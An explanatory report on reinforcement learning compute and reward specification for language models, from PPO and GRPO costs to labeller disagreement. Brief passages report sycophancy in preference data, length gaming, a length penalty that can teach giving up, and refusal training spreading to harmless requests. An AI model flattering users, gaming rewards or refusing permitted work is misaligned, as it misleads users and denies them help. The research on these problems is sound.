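Generating many answers at once is faster because the GPU can fetch the parameters once for all of them. Saving memory therefore also saves time, since it leaves room for more answers. In the experiments on Llama 7B, PPO with LoRA had room for one answer at a time on each GPU and took 17.2 seconds per answer for generation and scoring, compared with 1.5 seconds for the update. Hydra-PPO had room for four answers, which cut generation and scoring to 4.9 seconds per answer.

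Even with large batches, generation takes most of the time. *SRT* (2026) reports an average of 65% of training time across four reinforcement learning algorithms with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports 58% to 71% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and *BatchGen* (2026) gives 60–80%. But in the estimate for InstructGPT, generation accounts for only about a fifth of the operations in the reinforcement learning loop. As Lambert points out, this gap is why reinforcement learning has a smaller share of a developer's operations than of its GPU-hours.

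InstructGPT probably had the same imbalance. Adding the pretraining text doubled the training time, so the reinforcement learning loop took half of the total. If the pretraining text made up five-sixths of the operations, as estimated above, the loop made up one-sixth, and each of its operations took about five times as long as one on the pretraining text.

SFT can also reuse the same answers for 16 passes. In reinforcement learning, the policy has to generate new answers because each update changes what it would write. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of ways to speed up this generation, calls it a bottleneck that neither pretraining nor SFT has.

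### Waiting for the longest answer

In the simplest arrangement, the update cannot start until every answer in the batch is complete. *EfficientRollout* timed one batch with Llama 3.1 8B. Half of the answers were ready within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last one took about 123 seconds. The GPUs therefore spent about three-quarters of the time on the last 1% of answers.

*BatchGen* describes a typical setup in which 16 GPUs generate 256 answers, 16 on each. Towards the end, at most eight answers remain, each over 40,000 tokens long, so at least half of the GPUs are idle. This last phase took 30–80% of the generation time. Spreading the remaining answers across the idle GPUs and using lower-precision numbers shortened generation by only 5–10%.

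OpenAI limited InstructGPT's answers to about 1,000 tokens, so waiting for the model to generate them must have been a much smaller problem in 2022. The problem grew with models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. According to *SortedRL*, a leading 32-billion-parameter reasoning model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes to generate one batch of answers. Training a chatbot to give short replies would not involve such long delays.

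### Failed runs and fragile settings

Published compute figures usually cover only the run that worked. Ouyang and colleagues say that their total, including experimental runs and data collection, was a fraction of what GPT-3 cost, without saying how large. With two failed attempts of the same size before it, the final reinforcement learning run would have brought the total to 180 petaflop/s-days, or 5% of the compute used for pretraining. SFT also needs some trial and error, and OpenAI tried five learning rates for the 175-billion-parameter SFT model.

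But PPO can fail in more ways. Santacroce and colleagues call its results "highly inconsistent". On questions from the Stack Exchange websites, their PPO models often learned to repeat their answers, and several further attempts did not fix this. A version that saved more memory by sharing one set of added matrices between the policy and the value model was so unstable that finding workable settings took several tries. The researchers also had to watch the reward during each run and pick the best point before any obvious breakdown.

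Newer systems have a problem that SFT does not, because developers usually generate answers with one piece of software, built for speed, and update the model with another. The two can give slightly different probabilities for the same token, and PPO's updates depend on ratios of these probabilities. The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, because a tiny numerical difference can send a token through different sub-networks in the two programs. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training after pretraining, deals with this by recording which sub-networks each token used during generation and reusing them in the update.

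The recipe runs reinforcement learning on the same software as SFT but adds the generation loop, the reward and "stability-critical configuration choices". The developers also had to double the 64,000-token limit on answers in the middle of a run, because too many of the policy's answers to programming tasks were hitting it and training ignored those answers. This work takes engineers' time, which counts of operations don't include. Lambert describes reinforcement learning on leading models as "mostly an engineering, stability, and throughput problem".

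### Dropping the value model

Reinforcement learning no longer requires everything OpenAI used in 2022, so the comparison between SFT and PPO could be misleading. The value model is the most obvious component to remove. With four models of equal size, it accounts for 112 of the 252 GB calculated above and about 40% of the operations in the loop.

Another way to judge a reward is to have the policy answer the same prompt several times and compare the scores. REINFORCE leave-one-out does this with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. If the policy writes *G* answers with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of answer *i* is its reward minus the average of the others:

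$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Suppose that four summaries of the gymnast's post score 1.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The first summary's advantage is its score minus the average of the other three, or 1.4 − 0.53 = 0.87, so training makes it more likely. The last summary's advantage is −0.73, so training makes it less likely.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in 2024, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ:

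$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

The average here is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the first summary has an advantage of 1.5 and the last one −1.27. The first method leaves the answer's own reward out of the average, but this makes little difference. Subtracting the whole group's average instead shrinks all four advantages by a quarter and keeps their proportions.

Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, and it can amplify noise when the rewards come from a reward model. If four answers score 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, the differences are probably noise, but the division makes them count as much as the differences between good and terrible answers to another prompt. This is less of a problem with rewards of 0 or 1 from an automatic check, because either all the answers get the same reward, in which case they give GRPO no training signal, or the rewards differ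 substantially.

Both methods give every token in an answer the same advantage. PPO's value model could in principle identify "San Jose" as the point where the summary went wrong, whereas GRPO would make the sensible words in that summary less likely along with the mistake. The effect on the sensible words averages out over many answers, because they also appear in good summaries, but this means training needs more answers.

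Lambert lists lower memory use, fewer GPUs and simplicity as the main attractions of methods without a value model. For 7-billion-parameter models, removing the value model cuts the memory requirement from 252 to 140 GB, only a quarter more than SFT needs. Using a verifiable reward removes the reward model too and saves another 14 GB. OpenAI would have saved only about 3% of the memory by removing its value model, because that model was so small. *PS-PPO* (2026) presents an RLHF method that has no value model and also reduces the computation and peak memory of each policy update.

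### Writing and updating at the same time

Removing the value model does not speed up generation, so developers have tried other methods. *Rufus-Air* stores most of the model in 8-bit numbers during generation, so there is less data to fetch for each token, and returns to 16-bit numbers for the update. *EfficientRollout* and *SRT* use speculative decoding, in which a method that needs little compute proposes the next few tokens and the model checks them together, which is faster than generating them one by one. *SRT* bases its proposals on the policy's earlier answers to the same question, which often resemble the new ones.

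A larger change is asynchronous reinforcement learning, in which some GPUs write answers continuously while others update the policy with whatever answers are ready. The system periodically copies the new parameters to the GPUs that write answers. A very long answer then doesn't hold up the other GPUs. The drawback is that some answers come from a version of the policy that is a few updates old. Researchers call these answers off-policy, and answers from the current policy on-policy.

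PPO has used slightly old data from the beginning, since only the first of the eight groups in each InstructGPT batch was strictly on-policy. Asynchronous training uses even older data and needs limits. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) used only answers written by a policy at most four versions behind the current one. They also ignored any token whose probability had fallen to less than half, or risen to more than five times, its value when the token was written.

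### When a value model pays for itself

By 2026 most open-source developers had abandoned the value model, but researchers were reporting better results than GRPO's with several new methods that kept it. Wei and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, investigated when each approach is better. Of their more than 1,200 training runs, 96 used language models and the rest used small networks to control a simulated pendulum or a running robot. In these experiments, PPO and GRPO used the same update rule but estimated advantages differently.

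The researchers' explanation starts from the direction in which an update moves the policy. The ideal direction would come from averaging over every answer the policy might write. A real batch gives only an approximation, and they measure how good it is by the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a useless one. For a batch of *B* answers the expected value is roughly

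$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

where ν is the amount of noise and *c* is the best match the method could reach with unlimited answers. A value model reduces the noise, but its predictions are imperfect and can point the updates slightly the wrong way, which lowers *c*. Larger batches cure noise and do nothing for a low *c*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that GRPO has a *c* of 1 and a ν of 1,000, while PPO has 0.9 and 200. With 100 answers per update, PPO is well ahead, at 0.52 to GRPO's 0.30. With 10,000, GRPO is ahead, at 0.95 to PPO's 0.89. The two are equal at about 3,200.

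The language model experiments broadly followed this pattern. A 3-billion-parameter model learned to solve mathematics problems, and a 4-billion-parameter model learned to carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer, with up to 64 turns per task. The table shows average test scores in per cent. It uses the best PPO setting at each batch size, which slightly favours PPO.

| Task | Answers per update | GRPO | Best PPO |
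|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 43.0 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 48.1 |
| Computer tasks | 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 |
| Computer tasks | 512 | 32.9 | 38.8 |
| Computer tasks | 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 |

GRPO needed larger batches to catch up with PPO on the longer tasks, and the same happened with the pendulum. When PPO relied heavily on its value model, GRPO was already ahead with 4 attempts per update if each attempt lasted 5 steps, but it needed 65,536 if each lasted 200. A single reward at the end gives less information about any one step when an attempt has more steps, and a value model can help work out which steps mattered.

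In mathematics, once batches reached 1,024 answers, GRPO clearly beat the version of PPO that relied most on the value model, but it only matched the versions that relied on it less.

On the computer tasks, PPO with 128 answers per update did about as well as GRPO with 512, and took an estimated 91 GPU-hours against 342. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours for training the value model beforehand, which all the PPO runs shared. Adding all of that to a single run brings PPO to about 141, still less than half of GRPO's total. Generating answers took about 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours, so a value model that reduces the number of answers needed can easily save more compute than its training uses. At 2,048 answers per update, the two methods scored about the same, but GRPO used 18–29% less compute.

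A method that uses less memory can therefore take more GPU-hours. A group with a few GPUs may have to choose GRPO because PPO does not fit in memory, even if PPO would finish sooner on a larger machine.

These results apply only partly to human feedback. The rewards in every run came from known answers and automatic tests, not from people's preferences. The value model also saw those answers and tests during training, and a task such as writing a good story has no obvious equivalent. In mathematics, however, hiding this information from the value model changed accuracy by less than one point. The computer tasks also had only one training run for each setting. The mathematics experiments are closer to InstructGPT, which wrote a single short answer to each prompt and used 64 answers per update. At that batch size, the value model improved accuracy in those experiments by about one point.

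## How reinforcement learning came to take a large share of training compute

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning (RL) took 1.6% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining. By late 2026, some developers were using more GPU time for RL than for pretraining the same model. Lambert compares the two stages for three models, in millions of GPU-hours.

| Model | Pretraining | RL | RL relative to pretraining |
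|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 | 0.14 | about 5% |
| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 | about 7.1 | over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 | about 0.44 | about 4 times |

Reflection AI pretrained Beam on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs for just under four weeks, then ran RL on about 10,500 GB300s for another four weeks. The RL run produced more than 100 million rollouts, according to Marshall's *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (2026), and the company describes it as one of the largest by any developer of open models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) attributes that model's progress partly to "a large, unified RL run" and partly to more efficient pretraining. The ratio for Inkling 2 Small is the least certain of the three because the company published the length of the pretraining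 run but not the number of GPUs. Lambert estimates that it used about 1,500. If it used 3,000, the ratio would be 2.

A high ratio of RL to pretraining compute can also come from a small pretraining run. Inkling 2 Small's ratio is nearly 80 times R1's, but its RL took only about three times as many GPU-hours. Most of the difference comes from its pretraining, which took about 1/24 as many GPU-hours as R1's. These hours are not equivalent, because DeepSeek used an older chip. Beam is a clearer case of growth in RL itself, since its RL took 50 times as many GPU-hours as R1's, on faster hardware.

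At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, Beam's RL run would cost about $21 million and Inkling 2 Small's about $1.3 million. A well-funded company can afford these amounts, but few university groups can. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) compares the situation to pretraining at the start of 2023 and says that complete training of this kind is quickly becoming less accessible.

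### Why GPU-hours overstate the operations

A GPU does fewer operations in an hour of RL than in an hour of pretraining because generating tokens is slow. Agent tasks cause further delays because the policy works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can run code, and the GPUs may have to wait for the sandbox to respond. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, also says it is hard to match the speed of the GPUs that generate answers to the speed of those that update the policy.

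To estimate developers' training costs, the research group Epoch AI assumes that GPUs reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining and 5–20% in RL. At the midpoints of those ranges, a GPU-hour of RL does half as many operations as a GPU-hour of pretraining, which would lower Beam's ratio from 1.7 to about 0.9 and Inkling 2 Small's from 4 to about 2. Across the full ranges, Beam's ratio could be anywhere between 0.2 and 2.3, so GPU-hours alone are not enough to determine which stage did more operations.

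Neither measure captures the full cost. GPU-hours are closer to what a developer pays, because idle GPUs also cost money, but they leave out the CPUs that run the sandboxes. Reflection used up to 883,006 virtual CPUs at once. It ran about 1.3 billion sandboxes, including those for evaluations and experiments.

### Estimates for whole companies

The largest developers disclose less about individual models. Lambert reproduces an estimate by SemiAnalysis, an outside firm, of how Anthropic and OpenAI divided their combined compute. The share for pretraining falls from 67% in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while the share for RL and other training after pretraining rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are projections or estimates.

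They also differ from the ratios in the table because a company's total includes experiments and failed runs. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that final runs were a small share of research and development compute at all three companies it studied, including OpenAI. If researchers try many RL methods for every one they use, RL's share of the company's compute can be far higher than its share of any released model's compute. The remaining 38% in late 2026 went to other work, such as answering customers' requests.

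Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), which is a large sum even with a wide margin of error.

The shift extends beyond companies that pretrain the largest models. By May 2026 Cursor, which makes programming tools, had disclosed that RL for its model Composer 1.5 took more compute than pretraining the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026).

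### How much of this is for human preferences

Most of the RL behind these newer figures, unlike InstructGPT's, teaches models to reason and act as agents, and its rewards come from automatic checks or AI graders. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling 2 Small on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. Many of the tasks had a grader that judged both the model's approach and whether its code passed the tests.

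Such tasks take far longer than writing a chatbot's reply. Lambert's November talk includes Microsoft AI's median times across a million rollouts on one day of a training run. A turn is one step in an exchange, such as running a command and reading the result.

| Type of task | Median minutes | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 | 1 |
| Questions about images | 2 | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 | 1 |
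| Tool use | 12 | 13 |
| Competitive coding | 34 | 1 |
| Web research | 51 | 89 |
| Web development | 58 | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 | 249 |

Of the eight types, instruction following is the closest to InstructGPT's training, although an AI grader could score it too. If a developer ran equal numbers of rollouts of each type, and the medians were also the averages, instruction following would take less than 1% of the total rollout time and software engineering 36%. These are shares of elapsed time, including any waiting, so the shares of GPU time could differ. But preference training would need far more rollouts than the other types to account for much of the total.

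Lambert lists other sources of overhead that tend not to show up in small experiments. Long rollouts take up more memory, AI graders need their own compute, and OpenAI put the compute for monitoring its models' reasoning at about 20% of that used to run the models.

The published totals do not show how much RL compute goes to training on human preferences. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes RL at Anthropic as a stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be "helpful, honest, and harmless", among other things, so a total for that stage covers training on human preferences as well as on tasks such as science and coding. The GPU-hours for Beam and Inkling 2 Small also cover RL as a whole.

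Spending on data also hints at AI laboratories' priorities. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, by 许, reports SemiAnalysis's forecast that the laboratories' data budgets would exceed $10 billion in 2026, and that a single high-quality software engineering task for RL could already sell for more than $10,000. A developer can reuse such a task for many rollouts, but it costs far more than a labeller's ranking of a few answers.

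The spending shows that developers can afford to use RL at scale. It is much weaker evidence that RL on human preferences is worthwhile, since a company could devote half its compute to coding agents and still prefer a simpler method for its chatbot's tone. Expense is a weaker objection to preference training than to agent training, though, because the rollouts are much shorter.

### Why developers pay

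OpenAI's models are the clearest evidence that RL can make models more capable without better pretraining. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model as GPT-4o, so for 18 months its gains came from RL and other training after pretraining. Figures from Kaplan's article, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises, fit this account. A lower pretraining loss means a model predicts text better, and a higher score on the capability index means it is more capable.

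| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3 despite clearly better pretraining. RL may not explain the whole difference, because o1 and o3 also generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, which takes extra compute with each use. But they learned to use that reasoning well through RL.

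Epoch AI believes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because extra spending brought better returns in the later stages of training. Practical limits on pretraining may also have mattered. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies that lacked enough compute in one place for a much larger pretraining run and needed what they had for experiments and serving customers.

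Early on, developers could also expand RL without adding much to total training compute. When RL takes 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 43%. Starting from Beam's ratio of 1.7, a tenfold increase would multiply the total almost seven times. Developers will find it much harder to repeat the early growth unless pretraining grows too or RL becomes more efficient.

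### Curves that level off

What a developer gets for each increase depends on the shape of the curve. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, discuss a scaling law that Khatri and colleagues proposed in 2025, in which the score follows an S-shaped curve as RL compute grows. One way to write it is

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

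Here *R*₀ is the score before RL, *A* is the score RL would approach with unlimited compute, and *C*ₘᵢ𝒹 is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain. The exponent *B* controls how steep the curve is.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, the midpoint is 10,000 GPU-hours and *B* is 1. It would score about 24% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 40% after 10,000, 56% after 100,000 and just under 60% after a million. The first two tenfold increases add about 16 points each, and the last adds about 3. A developer who stopped at 10,000 GPU-hours might see no sign of the ceiling.

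Ceilings differ between training methods, and choices such as the loss function and batch size can move them. A method that looks better with a small compute budget can turn out worse with a large one, so small trials are a risky way to choose between methods. The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Single runs on a model with 8 billion parameters took up to 16,000 GPU-hours, and the largest run used about six times that. Beam's RL run was roughly 70 times larger than that largest run, so the curves could help a developer plan a run of Beam's size but could not prove how it would turn out.

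### Splitting a fixed budget

Shen and colleagues studied how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and RL. Testing this with ordinary language models would have meant pretraining many of them, so the researchers used chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as sequences of chess moves. During RL, the models solved chess puzzles and received a reward of 1 if every move was correct and 0 otherwise.

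For each of four model sizes, the researchers started RL from several points in pretraining and recorded which combination of pretraining and RL gave the best result at each total compute budget. At small budgets, the best combinations used little RL, because it barely improved weak models. RL's share grew with the budget, rising from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

Most of the runs stopped well before their scores levelled off, so the researchers fitted a simpler law to the early part of the curve:

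$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

The term *f* is the score at a fixed reference amount of RL compute, *C*ᵣₑ𝒻, and depends on the pretraining loss *L*. The term *g* is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute and depends on the number of parameters *N* and pretraining tokens *T*. If *f* were 40% and *g* were 5 points, ten times the reference compute would give 45%. Better pretraining improved both the score and the gain from more RL compute, so the two stages complemented each other even though they competed for the same budget.

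The researchers used this law to estimate the best split for models they had not trained. The best share for RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million.

That trend supports a growing role for RL, but it does not show that Beam's split was right. The simulated budgets ended at 10²¹ operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ operations, including RL, so the gap could be as large as 100,000 times. Chess also has few possible moves and a certain answer to every puzzle. The researchers repeated part of the work with a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, and pretraining loss again predicted the score after RL, but they did not search for the best split. They also measured compute in operations, and RL would take a larger share if it were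 measured in GPU-hours.

The result also depended on how the models were scored. RL consistently raised the chance that a model solved a puzzle on the first attempt, but for the larger models it hardly changed the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. More pretraining was often the better way to raise that second chance.

### At most one bit per rollout

Critics of this spending argue that RL learns very little from each rollout. If the policy succeeds with probability *p*, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

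$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. That is 1 bit when the policy succeeds half the time, 0.47 when it succeeds one time in ten and 0.08 when it succeeds one time in a hundred. The length of the attempt makes no difference. Microsoft's median software engineering rollout lasted 93 minutes, and a pass-or-fail reward for it would carry no more information than one for a sum.

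A model trained by imitation learns from every token. If it gives the next token in an example a probability of one-quarter, seeing that token provides 2 bits of information, so an example answer of 1,000 such tokens provides 2,000 bits. A reinforcement learning rollout of the same length provides at most 1 bit.

The totals are even further apart. With pass-or-fail rewards, Beam's 100 million rollouts would have supplied at most 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes, using about four GPU-minutes per bit. At 2 bytes each, Beam's 501 billion parameters take up about a terabyte. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), the announcement of the company's first model, gives a pretraining total of 45 trillion tokens. At 2 bits per token, that is 900,000 times the most information Beam's rollouts could have supplied.

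Bits are not equally useful, however. Most of those in pretraining describe details such as which of two synonyms a writer chose, while the reward concerns what the developer wants. If a model already knows eight ways to approach a problem and only one works, 3 bits are enough to identify it. This fits what Shen and colleagues saw on easy puzzles, where RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On harder puzzles, RL sometimes brought out correct moves to which the model had given a probability below 5%, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

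Developers can also get more information from each rollout by choosing tasks that the policy solves about half the time. They can use a grade from 1 to 10, which can carry up to 3.3 bits, or on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model scores every token that the policy writes. Reflection penalised unnecessary tokens when training Beam, so the reward was not purely pass or fail. Applied carelessly, such a penalty teaches a model to give up, since giving up uses the fewest tokens. Ioannis Antonoglou, the company's chief technology officer, told Marshall that Reflection needed a very large amount of RL to make the model both brief and successful.

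The labellers' rankings limit how much a model can learn from human feedback. Four answers can be ranked in 24 ways, so a ranking of four carries at most 4.6 bits of information, and a ranking of nine carries at most 18.5. InstructGPT's 33,207 ranked prompts therefore held no more than about 610,000 bits, or 77 kilobytes, even if labellers had ranked nine answers for every prompt. The policy then generated 256,000 answers for the reward model to score. Generating more answers could help the policy make fuller use of the reward model, but it could not add information about the labellers' preferences.

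## Why human preferences are hard to turn into a reward

The rankings used to train InstructGPT held at most 77 kilobytes of information, and not all of it was about what people want. OpenAI wrote instructions describing a good answer, labellers used them to rank answers, and the reward model turned the rankings into one number per answer. Researchers call this work reward specification. Each step loses some information about what people want, and more labels can recover only part of it.

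### From customers to labelling instructions

Customers wrote most of the prompts, and the labellers who judged the answers could not see how the customers planned to use them. The labellers marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeller may read a prompt differently from how the customer meant it.

InstructGPT learned the preferences of a small group of labellers and, as OpenAI's researchers say themselves, partly those of OpenAI. The company hired about 40 labellers and chose them partly for how often their rankings agreed with its researchers' own, with a rough cut-off of 75%. The researchers also wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the US or Southeast Asia.

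Labellers had to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and these aims can conflict. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first on most tasks in the final evaluation, because that was what the researchers really cared about. If a customer asked for a leaflet claiming that a herbal tea cures diabetes, a labeller should rank a persuasive leaflet above a refusal under the training instructions, but below it under the evaluation instructions.

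The researchers had two reasons for the mismatch: the acceptable level of risk depends on the application, and a model that learns to refuse may also refuse harmless requests. But the reward model still learned a different order of priorities from the one OpenAI used to evaluate the trained model. With ten times as many rankings under the same instructions, the reward model would only have learned its original priorities more precisely.

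The researchers could not turn some concerns into usable labels. Earlier in the project, they asked labellers whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. They instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content. These were easier to judge, but an answer can be harmful without containing violent content.

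Even a sensible instruction to labellers can have unintended effects. InstructGPT's hedging may be an example, since Ouyang and colleagues suspect it came partly from the instruction to reward admissions of uncertainty. A careful labeller would reward them only where the uncertainty was real, but the reward model learns only which answers labellers preferred. If labellers usually prefer answers containing phrases such as "there is no clear answer", the reward model can easily fit the rankings by scoring those phrases higher, even on questions that do have a clear answer. The researchers did not test this explanation, but they thought that deliberately collecting prompts on which the model goes wrong could greatly reduce the problem.

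### How far labellers agree

The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A separate group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. The reward models predicted the first group's choices 72.4% of the time. This is close to the group's own rate of agreement, but it does not prove that the models had learned everything there was to learn.

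But agreement between two people is not necessarily the limit for a model. Suppose that on every comparison a share *q* of labellers would choose the more popular answer. Two labellers who choose independently agree if both pick that answer or both pick the other one:

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.726$$

This gives a *q* of about 0.84, so a model that always predicted the popular answer would match a single labeller 84% of the time. If instead 45% of the comparisons are obvious to everyone and labellers choose at random on the rest, two labellers would still agree about 73% of the time, but no model could match a labeller more often than that. The real limit for InstructGPT's data lies somewhere between these figures, so the reward models may have been anywhere from almost perfect to 11 points below it.

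Researchers can estimate the limit on accuracy directly when they have several judgements of each pair. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphic designs, has five ratings per pair. A typical rater matches the panel's majority 74% of the time. A model that got every clear case right and guessed on the split ones would score 77%, and the researchers treat any accuracy above 78% on this data as suspect.

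OpenAI could not make this calculation for most of its comparisons because it had only one labeller judge each, to save money. If *q* is 0.84, a majority vote of three labellers picks the popular answer 93% of the time but costs three times as much. Spending the same money on single judgements of three times as many prompts may well be better for training, since random mistakes tend to cancel out over many prompts. But single judgements don't show which questions divide people.

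People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat some of their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. This rose to 74% when they had first called one answer much better and fell to 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it suggests that much of the disagreement between labellers comes from inconsistency rather than different values.

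Some disagreement over which answer is better comes from different priorities. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven people about 21 pairs of answers on which AI judges had disagreed. Any two of the seven agreed on the better answer only 58% of the time, but they agreed 93% of the time on particular qualities, such as which answer was more concise. In one pair, the question was whether to buy a stand mixer with a tilting head or a lifting bowl. The first answer briefly explains that the lifting bowl is sturdier. The second is a funny complaint about getting buttercream on your wrist. All seven found the first more concise and the second more vivid, but they split three to three on which was better, with one abstention, and more careful labelling would not settle that disagreement.

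### Long and agreeable answers

Errors that most labellers share are harder to deal with than random ones, because collecting more labels does not cancel them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeller who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. Someone paid to rank answers may not have much time to check a confident claim.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that answers in existing preference data were more likely to be preferred if they matched the user's views. People and reward models also sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistake over a correct one. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found a similar problem with length. In three settings, longer answers accounted for most of the increase in reward during RLHF.

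A preference for longer answers can be legitimate, because they may contain more of what the user needs. Cao and colleagues found that wordier answers tended to win in one public preference dataset and to lose in another, where benchmark criteria decided the winner. A developer who wants to correct for length therefore has to decide how much of the preference is legitimate, and cannot do so from the comparisons alone.

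### What one score leaves out

The scores would say less than they seem to even if labellers agreed perfectly. Because the reward model's training only ever compares answers to the same prompt, the zero point can differ from one prompt to the next. Adding any amount *f*(*x*) to the score of every answer to prompt *x* leaves those differences unchanged:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad r'(x,y_w) - r'(x,y_l) = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

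If an answer about gymnastics scores 2 and an answer about tax scores −1, the gymnastics answer is therefore not necessarily better. OpenAI shifted all the scores by the same amount, but that did not remove the ambiguity. This does little harm in reinforcement learning, which mainly depends on how answers to the same prompt compare. It matters more if a developer wants to keep only training examples above a certain score, or to know whether the best of four poor answers is good enough to send.

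In the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two answers' rewards reflects how reliably people choose one over the other, not how much the choice matters. If everyone rejects an answer in one pair because it misspells a name, and everyone rejects an answer in another pair because it gives a dangerous drug dose, the formula makes the reward gap equally large in both pairs.

Disagreement makes this worse. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Some of its answers mention the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of the users are well off and lose 1 point of usefulness by reading about the grant, while the other 40% have low incomes and gain 10. Mentioning the grant helps by 3.4 points on average:

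$$0.6 \times (-1) + 0.4 \times 10 = 3.4$$

But 60% of users prefer the answer that leaves out the grant. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of that answer.

The policy then learns to leave out the grant for all users, not just for 60% of them. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a reward gap of 0.41 offsets the KL penalty on a log-probability difference of 20, so the penalty would do little to stop the policy from omitting the grant nearly every time. An answer that first asked about the student's finances might suit both groups, but the policy would learn to give it only if it wrote such answers during training and the reward model scored them highly.

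Siththaranjan and colleagues call the student's income "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that a reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. Borda count is also a voting rule, and voters can gain under it by misreporting their preferences, so a labeller who wanted to influence a chatbot might exaggerate.

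Borda count ranks answers in the same order as average usefulness if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. The Pell Grant example breaks that condition because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about, say, essay deadlines. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average usefulness from comparisons alone, however many it has. To do that, a developer would need other information, such as how strongly people feel or which group they belong to.

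The criterion a labeller uses can also be hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public Anthropic dataset in which people judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness judgements, one on the harmlessness judgements and one on both. Then they measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get round a model's safety training.

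| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

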